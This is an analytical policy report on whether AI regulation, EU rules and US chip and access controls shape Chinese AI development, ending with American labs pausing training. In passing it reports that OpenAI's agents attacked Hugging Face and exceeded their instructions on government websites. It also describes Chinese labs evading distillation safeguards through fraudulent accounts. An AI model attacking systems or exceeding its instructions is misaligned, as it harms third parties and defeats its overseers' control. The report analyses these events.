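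Companies in both countries are working on recursive self-improvement, but according to Chan, Chinese developers have less compute and are progressing more slowly, so they think AI takeoff is still far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and they care more about secure supplies and the use of AI across the economy. That explains why Beijing would regulate chatbots strictly without limiting frontier development.

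His account describes officials better than laboratories. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal, and the leaked record of a May 2026 investors' meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder is committed to building it. If the laboratories are right about how soon AGI could be built, officials' priorities could change quickly. For now, China's strict content rules are weak evidence that it would accept limits on how powerful models can be.

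### Did regulation slow China?

Sheehan argued in June 2026 that China largely caught up despite regulating heavily. When the 2023 measures took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap seemed likely to widen. Instead, Chinese companies began to produce models that competed with American ones and did more with less compute. He does not think regulation caused this, and he advises Washington against copying Beijing. He thinks researchers, capital and compute matter far more than policy, but that China also helped its companies keep innovating by issuing narrow rules and revising them often.

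This counterexample disproves the claim that regulation as such means defeat. It also bears on the American laws in dispute, because China's registration and testing requirements are far heavier than anything in Trump's order, and no American state makes a developer pass a test of thousands of questions before release. Anyone who expects California's law to give China the lead has to explain why stricter rules did not cripple DeepSeek or Alibaba.

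The best Chinese models still trail by some months, and Sheehan himself writes that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year. It is therefore more accurate to say that the gap narrowed and then persisted than that China "caught up".

Any of several other causes in the same years could have hidden a slowdown caused by regulation. Chan attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and more efficient models. Chinese laboratories save compute by favouring designs in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, and by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Chan also credits them with real inventions and thinks distillation alone cannot explain their progress.

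We can't measure how much regulation has slowed Chinese AI, because there is no unregulated China to compare with. If Chinese laboratories would now be four months behind the United States instead of seven without the 2023 measures, an observer would still see strict rules followed by rapid progress, as Sheehan does. China may also have lost a second DeepSeek among the companies that gave up generative AI, but their departure may equally have left more chips and engineers for stronger rivals.

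The kind of rule matters even more. Sheehan was defending safety testing before release, three months before Amodei called for pacing, and the Chinese evidence suits that argument. It cannot show how much a limit on compute or automated research would slow AI development, because China has never imposed one.

China was also behind the United States while it regulated. When Chinese companies had to wait for approval, American companies kept releasing stronger models that the Chinese companies could learn from. An American laboratory held back by its own government would have no stronger rival to copy. That matters little if a rule only delays releases, but if it slows the research itself, the United States would feel the full effect without the help that China had.

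## Do AI rules in one country change AI development in others?

China's rules bind companies that serve the Chinese public. A law can also affect companies abroad, because they may obey it to keep their customers in that country or because other governments may copy it. Either response would weaken the claim that American rules would hold back only Americans. But companies, investors and researchers may leave for a country with fewer rules, as opponents of regulation fear.

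### Selling into the European Union

The European Union (EU) has the AI law with the longest reach. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes this to include selling access through a cloud service, offering a free app or posting a model in a public online library. A Chinese laboratory that publishes an open-weight model has therefore probably put it on the EU market.

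Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control. That threshold is a tenth of California's and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

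Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models and ordering changes. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

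The EU's AI Act exempts AI for purely military, defence or national security purposes, models built solely for scientific research, and research and testing before a model goes on the market. Under the Act, a laboratory in Hangzhou can train whatever it likes for use in China. If it plans to sell in Europe, however, the Act can affect training, because the Commission counts a model's life from its first large training run. A developer that expects to use more than 10^25 operations in training may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The EU can thus affect how Chinese companies develop the models they want to sell in Europe, but not their other models.

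### How Chinese developers have responded

The European Commission offers developers a voluntary code as a simple way to prove that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are not on the list, but neither is the American company Meta, which refused to sign and called the code too restrictive, according to TechInformed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does, so a missing signature is weak evidence of defiance.

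A second code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. In *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, Zhang Ying (2026) counts about 190 signatories and names only one Chinese company among them, the computer maker Lenovo. Zhang thinks that if Chinese developers sign and expand in Europe, Beijing may restrict the export of their best models' weights, but if they stay out, they face costlier checks and have no say in how the rules develop. They have European business to lose, since Siemens, for instance, has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its engineering software.

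The European Commission has begun to test whether foreign AI companies will cooperate. In late August it sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later confirmed that Chinese startups were among them (Dunya News, 2026, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*). About ten companies were asked about safety and about twenty about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*), but Virkkunen did not say which questions the Chinese companies received. The requests are binding, and a company can be fined for ignoring one (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In October Virkkunen was still assessing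 the replies.

Some Chinese companies choose to exclude Europe from their AI releases. Tencent (2025) released an image model under a licence that does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. AI rules may be the reason, but copyright or privacy law could explain it equally well. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU can pass its duties to whoever later builds the model into a European product. Tencent Cloud likewise makes its customers responsible for complying with the EU and South Korean AI laws.

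### Italy and DeepSeek

Italy has gone further than the rest of the EU in restricting a Chinese chatbot. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it handled users' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. The authority then barred it from collecting, processing or storing Italian users' data until it resolved the authority's concerns, as Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores.

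DeepSeek behaved differently towards Italy's competition authority, hiring a law firm and negotiating. The authority, which also protects consumers, had objected that DeepSeek did not warn people clearly enough about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. It closed the case on 16 December 2025, according to Cordone's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. Reuters reports that DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning on its chatbot and to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations. The company had 120 days to report its progress or face a fine of up to €10 million. In The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), Fang Liang of Concordia AI says the new warnings and terms are fairly easy to deliver but the technical improvements are harder to guarantee.

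South Korea got a similar result faster. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025, after the privacy regulator found fault with its handling of data, and resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy. Australia and Taiwan barred the chatbot from government devices, which protects official data but does not require the company to change its practices.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek began by ignoring foreign law, but in Italy and South Korea it gave way on some points once it risked losing users. It offered warnings, privacy terms and a promise about accuracy. Neither country tried to influence how powerful its next model would be, and losing access to Italian app stores did not stop DeepSeek from building one.

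### Would American state laws catch a Chinese laboratory?

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties in California and New York. DeepSeek does not publish its accounts. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese model companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported 2024 revenue of only about $44 million and $31 million, respectively, though their sales have since grown quickly.

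The compute test probably excludes more Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 operations in training, by outside estimates, or roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26. Newer Chinese models are larger, but distillation reduces the compute they need, so a state law could exclude a Chinese model nearly as capable as the American models it covers. This is less likely under the EU's lower threshold.

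### Do other governments copy?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because making one product costs less than making several versions. Those companies have a reason to ask their own governments for the same rule, so that competitors at home bear the same costs. Bradford expects the effect when the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict, customers can't easily move away, and the company can't cheaply split its product by country.

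AI satisfies the last condition only in part. A company that trains one model for all its users removes pirated books for everyone when it removes them from the training data, but a warning on the Italian version of its chatbot appears only in Italy. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of GovAI predicted in 2022, two years before the AI Act passed, that parts of it would spread, especially through large American companies.

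The best measurement comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. Christian Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before that date to six months after it. Websites cut their contacts with outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and tracking services, even when the GDPR did not bind them. Google lost less business than its smaller rivals and gained market share. The GDPR thus changed what companies did outside its reach, though the change concerned a routine commercial practice that most websites could easily give up.

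Governments have borrowed from the EU too. Like the GDPR, China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 can apply to foreign companies and ties fines to turnover, up to 5%. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI much like the EU's "high-risk" one, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), much lower than the EU's.

China's measures on generative AI took effect a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, and its labelling rules came eleven months before the European ones. The EU had published a draft of its law in 2021, which may have influenced China's rules, but China's concern with political content has no European model.

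Countries can also copy looser rules. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) suggests that American deregulation in 2025 may have contributed to European delays. If that is right, American rules matter abroad partly because other governments can use their absence as an excuse to delay their own.

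### Do companies and money move?

Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental law, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Studies of the GDPR are less favorable to his claim.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They reported in a 2018 working paper that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison covers only the first months, and it cannot show whether the missing money went to American companies, which would have helped a competitor, or was not invested.

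Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The GDPR also applies to foreign apps with European users, so developers could not escape it by moving abroad, and many stopped. Most of these developers were small, which makes them a poor comparison for a frontier laboratory. A compliance cost that ends a hobby project hardly matters to a company that spends billions on chips.

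On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% over the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose sharply, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. OpenAI restored access after adding privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

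The study measures the harm a ban does to AI users, not its effect on where companies build AI, so it supports only a narrow point in the argument about China. Users who lose a product for a month look for ways around the ban, so withholding American models from the US public would push some Americans towards other available models, including Chinese open-weight ones.

### Stem cells: a limit on research money

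In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue, to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state-government money. Other countries did not follow as a group. Britain, which had widened the permitted uses of embryos in research a few months earlier, kept its policy.

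Jason Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern counted the American and foreign papers that built on early discoveries in human embryonic stem cell research, and used the trend in comparable research to estimate what Americans would otherwise have published. In the years after the decision, American output was 35 to 40% below that estimate, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came from scientists at elite American universities and from those who worked with partners abroad. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick counted papers on human embryonic stem cells directly and found that the American share fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004.

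The United States quickly lost ground because of its unilateral limit, while foreign laboratories carried on, but it kept its place in the field. The case is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, private money remained legal, so American scientists could continue, whereas a federal pacing law would bind the private companies that do nearly all the frontier work. Second, American scientists recovered partly through foreign partners. Gallo and colleagues analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that American and Chinese researchers write together less often than their output would predict, and that the gap has widened since 2000. American AI researchers would therefore be more likely to find partners in Britain or Germany than in China.

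### Encryption: a limit on exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with a network of ordinary workstations. American companies could sell stronger products at home, but many did not want to maintain two versions.

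In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong methods that American companies could not freely export. Eric Young, an Australian programmer, had co-written a free library that became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses to protect its traffic. The US government dropped most of its export limits in January 2000.

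The survey counted products but did not measure their quality or sales. It also cannot show how many would have existed without the American limits, since foreign mathematicians and programmers would have been interested in encryption anyway. It does show that the limits failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners. The US government had some success in persuading other countries to adopt limits too. In December 1998, 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that includes Russia but not China, agreed to limit exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. That limit lasted about two years.

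### What could carry over to frontier AI

None of these studies looked at a frontier AI lab. The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models are four months old, the GDPR studies look mostly at websites, small apps and startups, and the older cases involve research that a university group or a few programmers could do.

Market access is the effect most likely to carry over, because it has already influenced a Chinese AI company, though its limits should carry over too. American or European rules could make Chinese developers add warnings, publish documents or test a model before selling it abroad, but could not make them give up a more powerful model at home. A laboratory that cared more about reaching AGI than about foreign sales could leave those markets, as Tencent does for one model through its licence.

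Frontier AI companies seem less likely than app makers to move abroad to escape regulation. They can't easily move their data centres, and a law that applies to anyone serving American customers would still cover them abroad. The more likely loss is the one in the stem cell case, where work slowed at home while foreigners continued. How much foreign AI developers would gain depends on what they need. Foreign programmers could replace American encryption using a computer and published mathematics, but Chinese laboratories need chips, which Washington already restricts.

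## What have American chip and access controls done to Chinese AI?

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China. Only a few companies make these chips, whereas programmers anywhere could write encryption software. The chip controls are American laws written to slow a rival, so they are the most direct test of whether one country's law can shape AI in another. They are still little help in predicting how Beijing would respond to a safety rule, because a chip control isn't a rule Beijing could copy.

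### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and some chipmaking machines, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with the H800, a version for China whose slower connections between chips kept it within the limits.

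BIS closed that gap a year later. From October 2023 it judged chips by how much computing power they pack into a given area instead of by the speed of their connections, and it required licences for shipments to 43 countries to catch chips being rerouted to China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence system with quotas for many countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it. They kept the older limits on China.

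Washington changed course several times in 2025. In April it required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, but by the summer it had cleared the H20 for sale again. In September it extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it, but BIS (2025) suspended this rule for a year from 10 November.

The largest reversal concerned the H200, a chip much stronger than the H20 but about 18 months behind Nvidia's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States, buyers had to screen their own customers, and shipments to China could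 not exceed half the number sold to American users. Washington also collected a 25% tariff.

Licences came quickly, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. House records show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

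Beijing was now the main obstacle. In May, ten approved buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

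Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but for most of this period they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to close this route. Its new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes that conversion from TechCrunch. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, so it is too early to measure its effects.

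The BIS restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may have a weak legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had told companies for years that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had backed a bill in Congress that would have given it the authority it now claims.

### How short of chips is China?

Chinese laboratories say they lack compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than Google's Gemini 3 Pro because DeepSeek had less compute. These statements deserve some weight because admitting that its product is worse than a competitor's is against a company's interest,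 although a company might exaggerate a shortage to win state support.

In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers they identified, and China about 15%. Their list covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity, and they counted machines by location, so compute that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

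Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, can't yet fill the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would together provide 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both men were defending export controls when they gave these figures, and a breakthrough in Chinese chip-making would overturn McGuire's forecast.

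None of these numbers isolates the effect of the controls. American companies also spend far more on AI, so China would probably have less compute even with free trade. The licence records are better evidence because they show how much Chinese companies wanted to buy once they could ask. The 879,000 approved chips are more than four times Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's annual output. Demand on that scale for a chip 18 months out of date suggests that Chinese companies would have bought much more compute without the earlier controls.

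The controls took time to have an effect, which complicates the best-known case against them. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which shocked investors in January 2025, on H800 chips that the first version of the rules allowed. R1 therefore shows what a skilled Chinese laboratory could do with those chips, but it is weaker evidence about the rules after BIS tightened them.

### Efficiency, open models and Chinese chips

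Restrictions may also push Chinese developers to work without American technology. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for this effect in what Chinese programmers and researchers did around American policy announcements. They argue that uncertain access to foreign chips and services makes open-weight models more valuable, because a company can run and adapt them on its own machines.

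Their main measure is the fork, a copy of a GitHub project that a programmer makes to work on it. They counted forks in the weeks around four dates: the signing of the CHIPS Act in August 2022 and the control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these dates, forks of projects on large language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese programmers and 0.012 among American ones. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork of each project every seven or eight weeks.

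The comparison with Americans accounts for anything that affected both countries alike, such as a popular new model. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, to account for changes in Chinese programming in general. They report an association and don't claim to have proved causation.

There are reasons to doubt even the association. The study assigns programmers to countries by time of day, counting activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, a working day in India or Germany counts as Chinese, and so does a morning in New York. Most of the week before the October 2022 rule was a national holiday in China, so the following weeks would look busy by comparison. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 rule, and that alone could have drawn Chinese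 programmers to language-model projects. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidized American factories and took no chips away from China.

Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls China published more papers, compared with the United States, on ways to save compute, such as compressing models or running them on phones. But they counted these papers rather than measuring their share of all Chinese AI papers. China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly, so part of the rise would have appeared even if Chinese researchers' interests had not changed.

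The use of open-weight models in Chinese AI has clearly grown. Alibaba released more than 100 from one family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot became more open after keeping part of their work closed. American researchers now mention Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do. But Beijing put open source into its five-year plan in 2021, before the controls, and a company that trails the leaders has a commercial reason to give its models away, so the controls may have strengthened an existing policy.

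China was already funding its chip industry before the October 2022 controls. Its state investment fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024, so funding grew only a little faster between the second and third rounds than between the first and second. Chinese chip buyers changed more than state funding did. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years (Silicon UK, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Hits Out At US Chip Export Controls*, 2025).

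Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200 chips is the best evidence that the controls changed Chinese policy. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told TechCrunch that Washington offered better chips than Huawei's in large numbers and Beijing largely refused them. Chinese officials reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities and wanted companies to buy domestic chips. A government interested only in compute for its laboratories would have let the chips in. Part of China's shortage in 2026 was therefore Beijing's own choice, and supporters of the controls can't count that part as their achievement.

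### Smuggling

In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, or 70% of Kessler's limit for Huawei's 2025 production. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Their estimate is consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate that rented and smuggled chips together supply more than two-fifths of China's AI compute.

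Prosecutors have documented much less. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. A larger suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. Press reports allege that many of them went to Chinese companies. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. The Justice Department is investigating, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of frustrating attempts to blacklist the company.

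The heaviest penalties fall on suppliers, because American authorities can reach them. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) list a $252 million penalty in February 2026 for Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines that had illegally sent about $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Chip controls affect China through companies that need to stay on good terms with Washington, so they have more force than a safety law that a laboratory in Hangzhou can disregard.

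### Copying American models

American companies also restrict who may use their models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and forbids competitors to distil its models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of breaking these rules through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* named seven. The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude (one request and its answer) that Anthropic attributed to each laboratory.

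| Laboratory | Disclosed in February | Disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times February's total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and not every exchange became training data. Moonshot, for example, sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model.

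CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts the February figure in context. Nathan Lambert estimated that 16 million exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Epoch AI estimated that all the worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they held fewer tokens than R1's training examples and can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress. The July traffic could matter far more.

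CNAS also explains that nobody can measure the benefit exactly, because a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either, because Chinese models are closest to American ones in science and coding, which may be the easiest skills to copy but are also the ones Chinese companies would choose to develop first. The Institute for Progress's figure of 6.5 months remains an informed guess.

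Anthropic sells a competing product, but it is not the only accuser. OpenAI has also named companies, and on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies by name of systematically extracting American models' abilities since 2024 (Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026)).

China's Ministry of Commerce gave the main reply. It called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the charges (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run *Global Times* when the newspaper covered an earlier accusation in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation'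 claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. The ministry has a point about the technique, which laboratories everywhere use on their own models, but its defence doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic reports some success with its new safeguards, saying that Z.ai gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model after they degraded the attempts. But Z.ai's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker protection. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, traffic moved quickly to another. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the public. These are the company's own accounts of its defences, and they suggest that a single company can protect a particular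 model while the copying moves elsewhere.

Tighter limits on access can also hurt Americans. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026 for fear that China would exploit them, and that Anthropic switched off public access worldwide while it sought clarification. Fable was generally available again by September.

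Withholding a model from everyone may delay a hospital's security team more than it delays Alibaba. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that well-equipped adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model in a little over a year on average, and ordinary defenders in nearly a year and a half. On those assumptions, an adversary has a 61% chance of having an equivalent after one year, and a defender has a 50% chance. The rates are illustrative, and withholding can still be right if a public release would help too many petty criminals.

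### A lead preserved or a rival strengthened

Supporters of the controls argue that they left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power, which its recent progress hides. Anthropic says that observers are wrong to treat fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, because much of it depends on abilities copied from American models (distillation), and copying on a large scale needs advanced chips. The argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame distillation if they catch up. A fair test would need both the chip rules and the defences against copying to hold for a year or more.

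Huang called the controls a "failure" and said they had given Chinese developers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake, and he was speaking before most of the evidence from 2026 was available. Beijing has since refused the H200, which supports his prediction about self-reliance more than his verdict on the controls as a whole. Huawei still makes far too few chips, and the Chinese companies that applied for H200s evidently agreed.

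Both sides could be right, because the controls can reduce Chinese laboratories' compute now and still give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. That tradeoff is worthwhile for someone who expects AI to transform military power before 2030. Someone who expects a long competition has more reason to worry, because American influence over Chinese AI depends on China needing American chips, and every Chinese company that switches to Huawei reduces that influence.

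Critics also say that the controls undermine cooperation on safety. Chinese officials describe them as an attempt to monopolise computing power, and China's AI safety framework lists them as a risk. The Commerce Ministry also promised unspecified countermeasures against the November rule. This suspicion makes Beijing more likely to see a proposal for pacing as another form of containment. Still, loosening the controls won little goodwill. Trump offered the H200 after talks with Xi, but Beijing left most of the chips in Hong Kong. A direct exchange worked better. In November 2025 Washington suspended its blacklist extension under a trade truce in which Beijing suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need.

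## How has China answered calls to slow down?

Beijing has mostly answered the pressure of chip controls with self-reliance and threats. Since August 2026 it has also had some American restraint to respond to, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed part of their training. The months since then are a small test of whether China will reciprocate, but a flawed one, because neither company made its delay conditional on a Chinese one and President Trump refused to slow down at all.

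### What the American companies held back

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks | An attack by its own agents, and the hacking skills of a coming model |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until it has more safeguards | Agents exceeding their instructions on government websites |
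| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | A wish for better safeguards first |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Reinforcement learning comes later and works by trial and error.

OpenAI acted 25 days before Amodei called for pacing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller ones. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy.

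OpenAI also began to monitor its models more closely, which takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute used by the work it monitors. An overhead of that size on all of a company's compute would shorten its lead by one to two months, according to Scott Alexander's conversion of compute into time. OpenAI monitors only part of its work this closely, so the lasting effect on its lead is probably smaller.

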